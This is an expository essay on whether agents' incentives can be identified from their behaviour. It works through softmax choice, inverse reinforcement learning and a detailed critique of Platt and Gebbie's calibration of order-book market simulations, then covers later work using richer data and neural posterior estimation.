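# Whether Incentives Can Be Identified from Behaviour: Market Models, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and AI Objectives

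## What it means to identify an incentive from behaviour

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers often want to infer an agent's incentives from its behaviour. The agent may be a trader, a volunteer in a laboratory or a trained AI system. Its incentives are what it gains from each outcome and how strongly it responds to that gain. The inference can fail because two agents with different incentives may behave in exactly the same way. Statisticians and economists call this an identification problem.

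*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the textbook example of the identification problem to Philip Wright, who in 1915 examined what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron, as if buyers wanted more of it when the price rose. It was actually a supply curve. Demand had been shifting, so the prices and quantities traced out how sellers responded. The data were accurate but contained very little information about buyers.

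### Markets in a simulation

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Platt and Gebbie (2016) use a typical one in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*. Its slow traders place orders from time to time, either as chartists, who follow the last price movement, or as fundamentalists, who bet on the price returning to an underlying value. Its fast traders act only when the price has just moved by more than a threshold. All orders go into a limit order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. At the end of each simulated minute, a matching routine pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, and the last trade sets the price.

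Some of the numbers in such a model are incentive parameters: they express what an agent gains from an outcome or how strongly it responds to that gain. Here each slow trader compares the profits of the two strategies, π_c for the chartist and π_f for the fundamentalist, and becomes a chartist with probability

exp(π_c/ζ) / (exp(π_c/ζ) + exp(π_f/ζ)).

The smaller ζ is, the more sharply the trader reacts to a difference in profit. Behavioural parameters, such as how often a slow trader places an order or how much it buys for each unit of price movement, describe what an agent does but not why. The rest are part of the market's rules, for instance the length of a trading session. In a follow-up, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), Platt and Gebbie made a similar distinction, asking whether a modeller can calibrate the order book's parameters even where those of agent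 behaviour resist calibration. The distinction is not always clear. For example, a slow trader's unmatched order lapses after 20 sessions, which could reflect a rule of the exchange or the trader's patience.

Most parameters in a market model are not incentives. Platt and Gebbie left ten parameters free in their main experiments but held ζ at 1. Failing to identify those ten therefore does not by itself show that incentives cannot be identified.

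Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its simulated output resembles observed data. Platt and Gebbie summarised the prices by five statistics, among them the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis (the weight of extreme values). They then combined the gaps between simulated and real statistics into a single number, the objective function:

f(θ) = G(θ)ᵀ W G(θ),

where θ is the list of parameters, G(θ) the list of average gaps and W a table of weights. A search routine looks for the θ that makes f smallest. It may have several equally good places to stop: *Large Population Models* (2025) warns that, since agent-based models are random and only partly observable, many parameter sets may be compatible with the same data.

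### Agents with rewards

Machine-learning researchers usually start from a single agent. In a simulated order book, Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, set up one expert trader among simpler ones. The state is the situation in which the trader chooses: the volume at the best buying price, the volume at the best selling price, and the trader's own inventory. The action is how much it trades on each side. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state and stands for what the agent wants. One version simply counted the orders the trader managed to fill. Another was

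r = 1 − exp(−α(h − β|i|)),

where h is the number of filled orders, i is the inventory, and α and β express aversion to risk. A trader with this reward wants to fill orders but dislikes ending up with a large position.

A policy is the rule or set of probabilities by which an agent chooses an action in each state, such as "with inventory at its limit, sell nine times in ten". The planner is whatever turns the reward into the policy, including mistakes and biases. Two traders who want the same thing share a reward function, but if one calculates the odds correctly and the other overreacts to its last loss, their planners differ and they trade differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the step from reward to policy as π = f(β, r, p), where π is the policy, β is a discount factor (the weight on future rewards), r is the reward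 and p is the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to. The planner is everything on the right-hand side except r.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. To do this, it must assume something about the agent's planner, which is also unobserved. Roa-Vicens and colleagues assumed that the expert traded optimally, in a softened sense that allows for randomness. They had written the expert's reward function themselves, so they could compare the inferred function with the true one.

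### A choice between two options

The trouble shows up in the smallest possible case. An agent chooses repeatedly between A and B. Let d be the reward from A minus the reward from B, and b the agent's sensitivity to reward. It picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·d)).

Psychologists fit the same rule, called softmax, to data from learning experiments, as in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*. The slow traders above also switch by this rule, with b = 1/ζ and d = π_c − π_f.

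Suppose the agent picks A 88% of the time. Solving the formula gives b·d = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The observer can learn only this product from the formula, not the separate values of b and d.

| b | d | P(A) | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Strongly prefers A, responds moderately to reward |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | Prefers A less, responds more sharply |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | Prefers B, and tends to choose what it likes less |

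The last row reverses the preference. Most people would rule it out by requiring b to be positive, which assumes that agents tend towards what they want. This assumption about the planner is reasonable, but no record of choices can confirm it. If the observer accepts it, they can conclude that the agent prefers A, but not by how much.

Information from outside the choices can help separate b from d. If A pays £3 and B pays £2, and the agent values money in proportion to the amount, then d is 1 and b must be 2. A second pair of options can also help. If the agent, with the same b, picks C over D 73% of the time, the product of b and the reward difference is about 1, half its value for A and B, so the first reward difference is twice the second whatever b is. Choices can therefore identify the ratio between preferences even when they don't identify the preferences' absolute strength or direction.

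### Points, sets and the data that count

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the standard definition, in which each parameter value θ implies a probability distribution P_θ for the observable data. The parameter is identifiable if different values of θ always imply different distributions. Values that imply the same distribution are observationally equivalent, as are the three rows of the table.

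The identified set contains the parameter values compatible with the data. If it has one member, economists call the parameter point-identified. If the data rule out some values but leave more than one, the parameter is partially identified. In the example, the identified set is the whole curve b·d = 2. Assuming b > 0 removes half of the curve and point-identifies the sign of d, but not its magnitude.

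Wright's market shows how one data set can settle one side's response and leave the other's open. Following Lewbel's version, let supply be Y = sX + ε and demand Y = mX + cZ + U, where Y is quantity, X price, Z income, and ε and U are random disturbances independent of income. The observer can learn how quantity and price each move with income:

φ₁ = sc/(s − m) and φ₂ = c/(s − m).

Dividing one number by the other gives s, the sellers' response to price, provided c is not zero (the supply curve can be traced out only if income shifts demand). The buyers' response, m, remains undetermined, because for almost any m there is a value of c that reproduces both numbers.

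Identifiability therefore always depends on the model, as Lewbel stresses, and on what counts as the data. Five statistics summarising a week of trading may fail to identify a parameter that the full list of orders would identify. Canova and Sala (2006) call this a limited-information problem in *Back to square one*, a study of macroeconomic models.

### Failures that more data cure, and failures they do not

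For the agent that picks A 88% of the time, the usual 95% confidence interval for b·d runs from about 1.5 to 2.8 after 100 choices and from 1.93 to 2.05 after 10,000. The uncertainty about the product is a practical non-identifiability, which here comes from limited data and can also come from noise or a weak estimation method. But b and d separately are no better known after 10,000 choices than after 100. This is structural non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

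*On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to tell structural from practical non-identifiability. The analyst holds one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the misfit. If the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, the plot is flat because the other parameters compensate fully. In the example, any b other than zero fits equally well once d is set to 2/b. If the parameter is practically non-identifiable, the misfit has a lowest point, but on at least one side it never rises high enough to rule values out.

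More data of the same kind cannot fix a structural failure, but a new type of measurement can, as the cash payoffs did above. For this reason, *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists applying an identifiability result to a model with a different measurement scheme as a common error. Even when a model is structurally identifiable, the available data may be too few or too noisy to give a usable estimate.

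### Three shapes of an objective function

According to Canova and Sala, a successful fit requires an objective function with a unique minimum and enough curvature around it in every direction that matters. With two parameters, x and y, the function is like a landscape whose height at each point is the misfit.

If f(x, y) = (x − 2)², the landscape is flat along y because y has no effect on f. In Canova and Sala's three-equation model of output, inflation and interest rates, the three parameters that govern how expectations of the future affect the present do not appear in the economy's responses to shocks. An economist who fits those responses therefore learns nothing about these parameters.

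If f = (xy − 2)², the lowest points form a curve along which a rise in x makes up for a fall in y, as in the two-option example. Economists call this curve a ridge because they often plot the function upside down, with the best fit at the top. In a standard growth model, Canova and Sala found nearly the same fit along a ridge from a discount factor of 0.975 with a depreciation rate of 0.005 to a discount factor of 0.99 with a depreciation rate of 0.03.

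A rough surface looks like (x − 2)² with random jumps added at every point. A minimum may exist, but the noise hides it, and a search routine settles in whichever dip is near its starting point. Platt and Gebbie found such a surface when they varied the numbers of fast and slow traders.

A perfectly flat direction or an exact ridge is a structural failure of identification, while slight curvature is a practical failure that finer data may improve, as Di Molfetta (2016) notes in *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*. Roughness can come from noise in the simulation itself, and averaging over more runs would smooth away at least some of it. Platt and Gebbie averaged only five runs for each parameter set in most experiments because a single calibration already took seven to ten hours.

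### Why a good fit is not enough, and how to test recovery

Every point on an exact ridge fits equally well, so an observer cannot use the quality of the fit to find the true point. Rawat and Rust show that a perfectly fitting reward can be constructed from any observed policy by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. The observed behaviour is optimal for that reward, but the reward is generally not the true one. For the agent above, this method gives rewards of −0.13 for A and −2.12 for B, which is the first row of the table, whichever row is true. Market models have a similar problem. Platt and Gebbie's two best parameter sets differed seventeenfold in how strongly chartists react to price changes, yet both matched the mean and standard deviation of the real log prices.

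Researchers cannot detect the error using real data because they don't know the true parameters, as *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) points out. They can use artificial data instead, in a parameter recovery test. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the method, in which researchers simulate data with known parameters, fit the model to them, and compare the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins tried it on a simulated learner choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The estimates of the learner's sensitivity to reward were good when the true value was between about 1 and 10, and worse outside that range. Very large sensitivities are hard to recover because they all lead to almost the same choices.

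*Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a simulator of social networks. Four parameters with true values of 2.00, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65 were estimated as 2.29, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.64. These results are encouraging, but the test used a richer summary of the network than the estimators meant for actual use, so the researchers had to check those estimators separately.

Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a best case, because the researcher fits the same model that generated the data. The result also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the learning rate and the softmax temperature (the inverse of b) offset each other so closely that the researchers could not estimate both. They set the learning rate to 0.06 for everyone and fitted the rest. Recovery then looked excellent,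 with correlations above 0.99, but this test supports the other estimates only if 0.06 is right. The researchers also repeated the analysis with six other learning rates. For agent-based models, *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports a "dearth of rigorous efforts" to show that the estimates are reliable.

When recovery fails, the cause still has to be found, and it is often a bug in the code. For the two-option agent, estimates of b and d from different starting points would scatter along the curve b·d = 2, all with the same misfit. If the search had instead got stuck in local optima, the misfits would differ. Simulating a hundred times as many choices then shows whether there was too little data or the two parameters cannot be separated at all, because more data reduces the scatter only in the first case.

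## The case from market models that behavioural parameters cannot be pinned down

Until late 2013, minimum transaction costs on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange made high-frequency trading largely unprofitable. Platt and Gebbie wanted to infer from prices how far such trading had spread after the exchange changed its charges. They tried to calibrate a simulated market that included fast traders to a real share's prices and see how many fast traders the best fit needed. They ended up calling this "essentially impossible". After a second study with a different model, they concluded more broadly in the abstract of *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* that modellers can calibrate parameters rooted in the structure of the market, but "those exclusively related to agent behaviors and incentives remain problematic".

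Platt and Gebbie were also arguing against the usual way of judging a simulated market, which is by whether it reproduces "stylised facts", patterns common to most real markets. For instance, extreme returns are more frequent than under a normal distribution, and large price moves come in clusters. Both patterns appeared in 50 runs of the first model they examined, by Jacob Leal and colleagues, with its original parameters. But if nobody can tie a parameter to data, it is unclear what a modeller learns by varying it, as Jacob Leal and colleagues had done with the number of fast traders to study flash crashes.

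### The first model and its order book

This is the model from the previous section, with its fast traders and its slow chartists and fundamentalists. Jacob Leal and colleagues published it in 2015. A slow trader acts about once every 20 minutes, and the size D of its order depends on its strategy:

chartist: D = α_c(P_{t−1} − P_{t−2}) + noise

fundamentalist: D = α_f(F_t − P_{t−1}) + noise

P is the market price, F is the underlying value, and α_c and α_f express how strongly each strategy reacts. Under both strategies the trader sets the price of its order by the same rule,

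p = P_{t−1}(1 + δ)(1 + z),

where δ is a small drift and z a random number with standard deviation σ_z. The underlying value follows a random walk with the same drift δ and its own random shocks, whose standard deviation is σ_y.

A fast trader triggered by a price move chooses at random whether to buy or sell. It sizes its order in proportion to the average order on the other side of the book, sets its price just past the best one there, and cancels any unfilled part at the end of the minute.

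All traders place their orders before any matching begins. The routine then takes pairs of bids and asks, trading the smaller of the two quantities at the average of the two prices, until no remaining bid is as high as an ask. Platt and Gebbie concede that this batching is "not realistic", since a real exchange matches orders as they arrive during the day. Batching is more like the auction at the end of a trading day.

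Older models of daily prices have no order book. Instead, they compute the price from a formula, such as a weighted average of traders' expectations, so every parameter in the formula affects the price directly. In the order-book model, a parameter affects the price only through the orders that trade. This difference is central to the paper's explanation of its results.

### Fitting the model to a week of prices

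The data were 2,300 one-minute prices of a single stock, the mining company Anglo American. The paper describes them as covering one week of trading, but the dates it gives, 1 to 5 November 2013, run from a Friday to a Tuesday and contain only three trading days. Many minutes had no trade, so the paper uses the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask.

Platt and Gebbie fitted the model by comparing simulated statistics, or "moments", with real ones, which economists call the method of simulated moments. They used the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis of the log prices, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) and the Hurst exponent (which describes how price differences grow with the length of the interval).

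The paper derived the weights in the objective function from the real data. It cut the price series into overlapping blocks of 100 minutes, drew blocks at random to assemble 10,000 artificial series, and measured how much each statistic varied across these series. A statistic that hardly varies gets a large weight. The procedure came from a 2013 study by Fabretti, who had applied it to a model of daily prices with results that the paper calls successful.

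Platt and Gebbie then used two methods to search for the parameters with the smallest misfit. For ten parameters, the Nelder–Mead simplex method keeps eleven parameter sets. At each step it reflects the worst set through the average of the others and keeps the new set if it fits better. Otherwise it tries nearer points and, as a last resort, moves all the sets closer together. To help the search escape local minima, where small changes no longer improve the fit, Platt and Gebbie occasionally shifted the sets at random and accepted a slightly worse fit. The second method, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of 100 parameter sets. It favours the better ones as parents, mixes their values and sometimes alters a value at random.

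### One parameter out of ten

Platt and Gebbie ran the simplex search 20 times and the genetic algorithm 10 times, from random starting values. The numbers of fast and slow traders started between 100 and 10,000, and the other eight parameters between 0 and 0.1.

More than half of the simplex runs ended with a similar misfit but very different parameter values, which depended on where each run started. The best fits matched the mean and standard deviation but not the kurtosis, which was 1.24 in the data and between about 2.1 and 2.7 in simulations with the best simplex parameters.

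Only the drift δ converged in the authors' judgement, with a 95% interval of 0.0004 to 0.0021. The simplex runs gave an interval of 3,611 to 7,746 for the number of fast traders, and the genetic algorithm did no better, with 3,335 to 7,881.

To see why, they varied two parameters at a time over 1,000 points, kept the others at their best simplex values, and plotted the misfit as a surface. Seven parameters had haphazard effects: the two reaction strengths, the noise in each strategy's order size, the scale of the fast traders' orders, and the numbers of fast and slow traders. The surface for σ_y showed a trend, but with a lot of noise. The surface for δ was smooth, and σ_z clearly affected it when δ was close to zero. The misfit stayed below about 5,000 even at the worst combinations of the seven parameters with haphazard effects, while a bad choice of δ raised it above 20 million.

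One objection is that five statistics cannot in general determine ten parameters, just as five equations cannot determine ten unknowns. Many parameter sets would then fit the statistics under any market rules. To test this, the simplex runs were repeated with only four free parameters (δ, σ_z and the two numbers of traders). The drift again had a narrow interval (0.0016 to 0.0063) and a smooth surface. The number of fast traders ranged from 2,082 to 8,935, and its surface was as haphazard as before. This rerun is better evidence than the main experiment, because a shortage of statistics cannot explain its result.

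### A model in which traders look at the book

At this stage Platt and Gebbie mostly suspected that the model was at fault. Its slow traders ignore the order book when they price their orders, and δ enters both the order prices and the underlying value, so a random walk might be hiding the effects of everything else. They needed a model that priced orders differently and chose one Preis and colleagues published in 2006.

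The second model has 250 liquidity providers, who place limit orders (offers to trade at a stated price), and 250 liquidity takers, who place market orders, which trade immediately against the best available limit order. Every order is for one unit. At each step, providers place limit orders with frequency α, takers place market orders with frequency μ, and each waiting order is cancelled with probability δ (δ does not denote drift here). Platt (2017) points out in *The Calibration of Financial Agent-Based Models*, the master's dissertation behind both studies, that this is much closer to continuous trading than the first model's batches.

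A provider places a buy order some distance below the best ask, or a sell order some distance above the best bid. The distance is random, and its average is roughly

λ(t) = λ₀(1 + C·x(t)).

λ₀ is the basic depth. The term x(t) measures how far the takers currently lean towards buying or selling, relative to how far they usually lean, and C is the strength of the providers' response to it. The takers' probability of buying wanders around one half in steps of size Δ.

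Platt and Gebbie fitted six parameters (λ₀, C, Δ, α, μ and δ) to the same prices with the same five statistics. All 20 simplex runs reached a similar misfit, again at different parameter values. When they plotted the misfit surfaces, λ₀ and C had a clear effect. The surfaces for the other four parameters were mostly flat, with steep regions at the edges. One such region is where market orders are nearly as frequent as limit orders and providers cancel often, so the book keeps running empty and the price jumps.

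The two depth parameters, λ₀ and C, had not converged in the six-parameter runs. The steep regions were suspected of interfering, so the other four parameters were fixed at their best values and a genetic algorithm was run eight times on λ₀ and C alone. This gave tight intervals of 193.3 to 196.6 for λ₀ and 18.7 to 19.4 for C. Eight runs on the other four parameters alone gave much looser intervals, such as 0.117 to 0.193 for the frequency of limit orders and 0.065 to 0.096 for the cancellation rate.

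### The matching conjecture

Two models with different rules for pricing orders had now produced the same pattern, in which only the parameters that set order prices had a clear effect. The paper concluded that the random walk in the first model did not cause this pattern. It conjectured that the cause is the order book with a matching routine, which both models share.

They start from a claim by Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo that prices in real markets are driven by the flow of incoming orders and by how the price responds to each one. A parameter that sets order prices acts directly on that response. A parameter with no definite effect on either, they argue, can affect the price only through the matching routine, which turns its influence into something close to noise. Models with a price formula have no such routine, which would explain why earlier researchers calibrated them more successfully.

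The part about order flow was tested on the sequence of trades, with each trade marked as started by a buyer or a seller. In real markets this sequence has a long memory: a purchase makes further purchases more likely for a long time afterwards, partly because large investors split their orders into many small ones. The Anglo American data had this property. The Preis model lacked it with its original parameters but had it with the calibrated ones, even though the calibration had used only prices. When the calibrated parameters were then changed one at a time, lowering Δ removed the long memory, and changing any other parameter did not.

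This is a modest success for calibration, because the correlations are much weaker in the simulated trades than in the real ones. In Platt's plots, the axis for the real trades reaches 0.35, while the axis for the simulated trades ends at 0.05. The result is also an example of partial identification, since the prices put a lower bound of about 0.03 on Δ but do not determine its value. Lower values fit the prices worse and do not reproduce the long memory, while higher values all do about equally well.

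The argument is weaker as evidence about the matching routine. Neither model was run with a price formula in place of the matching routine and everything else unchanged, which would have been the direct test. Auctions, whose rules are known, are another place to look for such a test. The comparison with daily models is also less clear-cut than it first appears, since the paper mentions that Fabretti too found a whole region of parameter sets with similar misfits, using a model with no order book. The two studies with order matching also use the same prices, statistics, weights and simplex search.

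The first model's rules suggest a simpler explanation for why the number of fast traders cannot be pinned down. The traders' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, so after a one-minute move of 1% only about one fast trader in twenty trades, and it buys or sells at random with equal probability. Adding thousands more such traders may hardly move the price under any method of matching.

The 2018 journal version of *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* is more cautious than the earlier version. Its abstract offers two readings. Either the calibration techniques were too limited, or the niches that traders exploit matter more for measurable prices than what the traders do to exploit them.

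### How much the searches narrowed

The intervals in both studies show where the search stops on average, though they are easily misread as ranges that probably contain the true parameter. Each is the average end point of the runs plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the end points and n is the number of runs. Four times as many runs would make the interval about half as wide without bringing any single run closer to an answer.

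The spread of the end points themselves is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published standard errors. The table compares this spread with that of values drawn at random from the starting range.

| Parameter (20 simplex runs each) | Starting range | 95% interval for the average end point | Standard deviation of end points | Standard deviation of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
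| **Jacob Leal model** | | | | |
| Drift δ | 0–0.1 | 0.0004–0.0021 | 0.0018 | 0.029 |
| Order-price noise σ_z | 0–0.1 | 0.016–0.043 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Chartists' reaction α_c | 0–0.1 | 0.025–0.111 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| Number of slow traders | 100–10,000 | 2,420–5,693 | 3,500 | 2,900 |
| Number of fast traders | 100–10,000 | 3,611–7,746 | 4,400 | 2,900 |
| **Preis model** | | | | |
| Basic depth λ₀ | 0–200 | 137–191 | 57 | 58 |
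| Depth response C | 0–20 | 11–21 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Limit-order frequency α | 0.1–0.5 | 0.155–0.252 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cancellation rate δ | 0–0.1 | 0.055–0.078 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Apart from the drift, no parameter in the table ended up much less scattered than random guesses. Some were more scattered, which is possible because the simplex can leave its starting range. The result for the number of fast traders is worse than the paper's own interval suggests. The paper says that calibration at least reduced the search region, but the 20 runs ended with a standard deviation of 4,400, so they did not narrow the range of 100 to 10,000 at all.

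The interval for the drift, δ, did narrow, and arithmetic shows why. If the market price keeps pace with the slow traders' orders, a drift of 0.001 a minute multiplies the price tenfold over 2,300 minutes. The mean and standard deviation of the price level therefore rule out all but tiny values of δ, however the market matches orders. But the interval is not an estimate of δ, since even at its lower end, 0.0004, the price would finish at about two and a half times its starting value. The best-fitting values in the two sets of runs were 0.00004 and 0.00002, well below the intervals. The best value in the four-parameter rerun was 0.000008, about 200 times smaller than the lower end of its interval. A few runs that ended badly probably pulled up the averages.

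### Roughness, flatness and a possible ridge

The haphazard surfaces of the first study are rough in the sense of the previous section, and much of the roughness may come from random variation between simulation runs. The published intervals imply that, in 50 simulations with the best simplex parameters, the mean log price varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the standard deviation of the log prices varied by about 0.03. Averaging five runs reduces these errors to about 0.04 and 0.012. Squared and multiplied by their weights, they add roughly 80 and 120 to the misfit. Two evaluations of the same parameters could therefore easily differ by a couple of hundred, unless both used the same random numbers, which the paper does not mention. In Platt's plot for the numbers of fast and slow traders, the whole vertical axis covers only a few thousand.

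Platt and Gebbie considered whether their method was at fault. They acknowledged that computing the weights meant inverting a nearly singular matrix, which can magnify small errors, and that the weights were larger for the mean and standard deviation than for the kurtosis. They argued that the method could not be the source of the noise because it had also produced a smooth surface for δ. But that surface rises into the tens of millions, and at that scale an error of a few hundred is invisible. The smoothness therefore shows only that δ has an enormous effect, and the method may still be too imprecise to detect small ones. If simulation noise hides the small effects, the failure of identification is a practical one.

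The surfaces in the second study were flat rather than rough, although both kinds were given the same label. The scale of the plots matters here too. The vertical axis for the two order frequencies runs to 1.4 million because of the steep region where the book empties, while the axis for the depth parameters runs from about 100 to 1,000. The slope that made the depth parameters "well-defined" would look flat on the order-frequency plot. The genetic algorithm's looser results do suggest that the other four parameters have weaker effects, but the plots alone cannot show whether those effects are weak or absent.

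Neither study shows a ridge, but their surfaces could not have revealed most ridges. Each surface varies two parameters and holds the rest fixed, so it misses any trade-off that involves three or more. Refitting all the other parameters at each step, as Wieland and colleagues do, would have revealed these trade-offs.

The model's formula suggests one ridge, between λ₀ and C. In λ(t) = λ₀(1 + C·x(t)), x(t) is typically around 1. If C is near 19, the 1 inside the bracket matters little, and the average depth is close to λ₀·C·x(t). The prices would then depend mainly on the product of λ₀ and C, just as the two-option agent's choices depend only on b·d.

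This bears on the most precise result in either study, in which λ₀ and C converged to about 195 and 19, close to the top of their starting ranges, 200 and 20. The best simplex run, which supplied the fixed values of the other four parameters, had λ₀ at 180 and C at 33, far above the range for C. The product of λ₀ and C was about 5,900 in that run and 3,700 in the later ones, while the starting ranges allow at most 4,000. If the misfit keeps falling as the product rises towards 5,900, and the genetic algorithm stayed within its starting ranges, it would have ended up near 200 and 20 every time. The tight intervals would then reflect the limits of the search. The study reports that the result agrees with the minimum visible on its misfit surface, but not which of the two pairs fits better, and the runs were not repeated with wider ranges.

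### The missing recovery test

A parameter recovery test would have resolved much of this. It would have meant simulating a week of prices with, say, 3,000 fast traders, treating those prices as the real data, and running the same searches. If the estimates had again scattered between 100 and 10,000, the cause would have been the statistics, the search or the model's structure, rather than a mismatch between the model and the Johannesburg market. Repeating the test with more runs per evaluation would have distinguished noise from a truly flat surface. Neither study reports such a test, nor do the method and results chapters of Platt's dissertation.

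A real market has no "true" value of α_c, because real chartists do not follow the model's equation, so it is uncertain even what it means for calibration to fail. Calibration to real prices can go wrong because the prices contain too little information about a parameter or because the model describes the market poorly, and the paper favours the second explanation. It used one week of data for one share, and notes that calibration might work better on other data.

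### Behaviour, market structure and incentives

The division between "market microstructure" and "agent behaviour" in the paper's conclusion is also partly a matter of labels. The paper counts λ₀ and C as features of the order book, but these parameters describe what traders do, namely how far from the best price a liquidity provider places an order and how it reacts when takers lean towards buying or selling. Likewise, δ and σ_z in the first model belong to the rule by which slow traders price their orders. The paper also classes the frequencies α and μ as behaviour with no direct effect on order flow, although they determine how many orders arrive. The results support the narrower claim that, in these two models and with these five statistics, prices carry more information about how traders price their orders than about how often they trade, how much they trade or how many of them there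 are.

Incentives are even harder to identify. None of the sixteen free parameters in the two studies is a payoff or a sensitivity to one. Traders in the Preis model have no profits and simply place and cancel orders at given rates. In the Jacob Leal model, profit matters only in the rule by which slow traders switch strategy, where ζ is held fixed.

At the model's original settings, that rule has little effect. The price starts at 100, and a typical order is for a tenth of a unit or less at a price about 1 away from the market's, so it gains or loses around 0.1. With ζ at 1, a profit advantage of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing a strategy from 50% to 52.5%. ζ would probably be hard to estimate from prices in such a market, so an experiment that treated it as a free parameter might well have failed too. Platt and Gebbie did not run that experiment, and none of the parameters they fitted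 corresponds to the "incentives" in their abstract.

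## The reply that better data and estimators recover the parameters

Platt and Gebbie reduced three trading days of one-minute prices to five statistics and could usually run only five simulations per parameter set. A defender of calibration can blame any of these limits. Perhaps the parameters do leave traces in a market, and a modeller with more data and a better estimator will find them. Later work largely supports this reply for parameters that describe what traders do, but the evidence is much thinner for the one parameter in these models that comes close to an incentive.

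### More than the price

Wang, Ren and Yang (2024), in *Alleviating Non-identifiability*, returned to the Preis model, in which Platt and Gebbie had been unable to pin down how often traders place and cancel orders. Suppose a modeller accepts every parameter set whose simulated data lie within a chosen tolerance of the real data. Wang and colleagues call the accepted region the non-identifiable set. They define non-identifiability as the probability that a randomly chosen parameter set falls into it:

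P = (volume of the non-identifiable set) / (volume of the whole search space).

The size of this region matters because two modellers who pick different accepted sets with equally good fits might disagree about whether a flood of market orders or mass cancellations caused a flash crash.

A parameter set that reproduces the price may fail to reproduce the volume of trades. If the modeller requires a close match on several series at once, only the overlap of their non-identifiable sets remains. Let r₁ be the share of the search space that survives the comparison with the first series, r₂ the share of the remainder that survives the second, and so on. With K series, the non-identifiability is the product r₁·r₂·…·r_K. If every share is one half, six series leave 1/64 of the space. Wang and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the product falls exponentially as long as each new series leaves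 a smaller share than the earlier ones did on average. In practice, the first few series account for most of the reduction. A series that repeats an earlier one, such as the price multiplied by two, rules out no further parameter sets.

To test the idea, they simulated an hour of second-by-second data with known parameters, then tried 10,000 combinations of α, the frequency of limit orders, and μ, the frequency of market orders. Fewer combinations matched as they added series to the price, and only the true one was left once they had added traded volume, returns and the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best ask). α and μ are two of the four parameters whose misfit surfaces had looked mostly flat in 2016.

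Volume helps so much because every market order in this model is for one unit, so traded volume is a count of market orders. With 125 traders who each place one with probability 0.025 per second, the expected count for the hour is 11,250, with a standard deviation of about 105. Volume alone therefore determines μ to within about 1%, and the modeller hardly needs a search algorithm. This is the best evidence that the earlier failure came from looking only at prices.

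The definition misses failures in which the values that fit form a curve, because a curve has no area. For the agent that chooses between A and B, that curve is b·d = 2. With a small enough tolerance, the measured non-identifiability is close to zero, although b could be almost anything. Like the 2016 surfaces, the grid test could also have missed trade-offs with the other four parameters, which Wang and colleagues held at their true values.

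They did let all six parameters vary when they calibrated the model to ten simulated data sets. On seven of the ten, using six series together gave a closer overall fit than using any single series. But they report how well the simulated series matched, not how close the estimates came to the true parameters, which they knew. Their result on real data, from a share traded in Shenzhen, also concerns fit. Using three series instead of the price alone reduced the squared error of the simulated price by 37.9%.

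More frequent data also narrow the range of parameters that fit well. In *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the same model and varied the two parameters that control the depth of orders. With one price every 30 minutes, the best 2,000 of 10,000 combinations fitted about equally well. With one price a second, the best-fitting region shrank to a small area. The region was also smaller when they measured misfit by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated prices, rather than by statistics such as the mean and standard deviation.

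This precision came with a rougher surface. For other pairs of parameters, Yang and colleagues found many separate local optima and had to design a stronger search algorithm to cope with them. *Estimation of Sentiment Effects in Financial Markets* describes a similar problem in a different market model, where strongly correlated parameter estimates can lead a search into any of many local minima.

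Both studies of the Preis model still discard information, because their measures of misfit compare how often each value occurs in a series and ignore the order. Yang and colleagues apply theirs to prices, so shuffling an hour of prices would not change the score. Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost information when they include returns, because each return depends on two successive prices.

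### Neural posterior estimation

A newer family of methods leaves it to a neural network to decide which features of the data matter. It also does away with the search for a single best parameter set. The aim is a posterior, a probability distribution that shows how plausible each parameter value is given the data. Neural posterior estimation has four steps:

1. The modeller chooses a range of plausible values for each parameter, called the prior, and draws thousands of parameter sets from it.
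2. The simulator produces artificial market data from each set.
3. A neural network trains on these pairs. One part, the embedding network, condenses each data set into a short list of numbers. The other part converts that list into a probability distribution over the parameters.
4. The modeller feeds the real data into the trained network and reads off the posterior.

In the third step, training adjusts the network to minimise

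−(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | s(xᵢ)),

where θᵢ is one of the N simulated parameter sets, s(xᵢ) is the condensed version of the data it produced, and q is the probability density that the network assigns to θᵢ. The network scores well if it gives high probability to the parameters that really generated the data.

The method reveals structural non-identifiability but does not remove it. For the agent that picks A 88% of the time, a well-trained network would return a posterior spread along the curve b·d = 2, and the probabilities along that curve would reflect only the prior.

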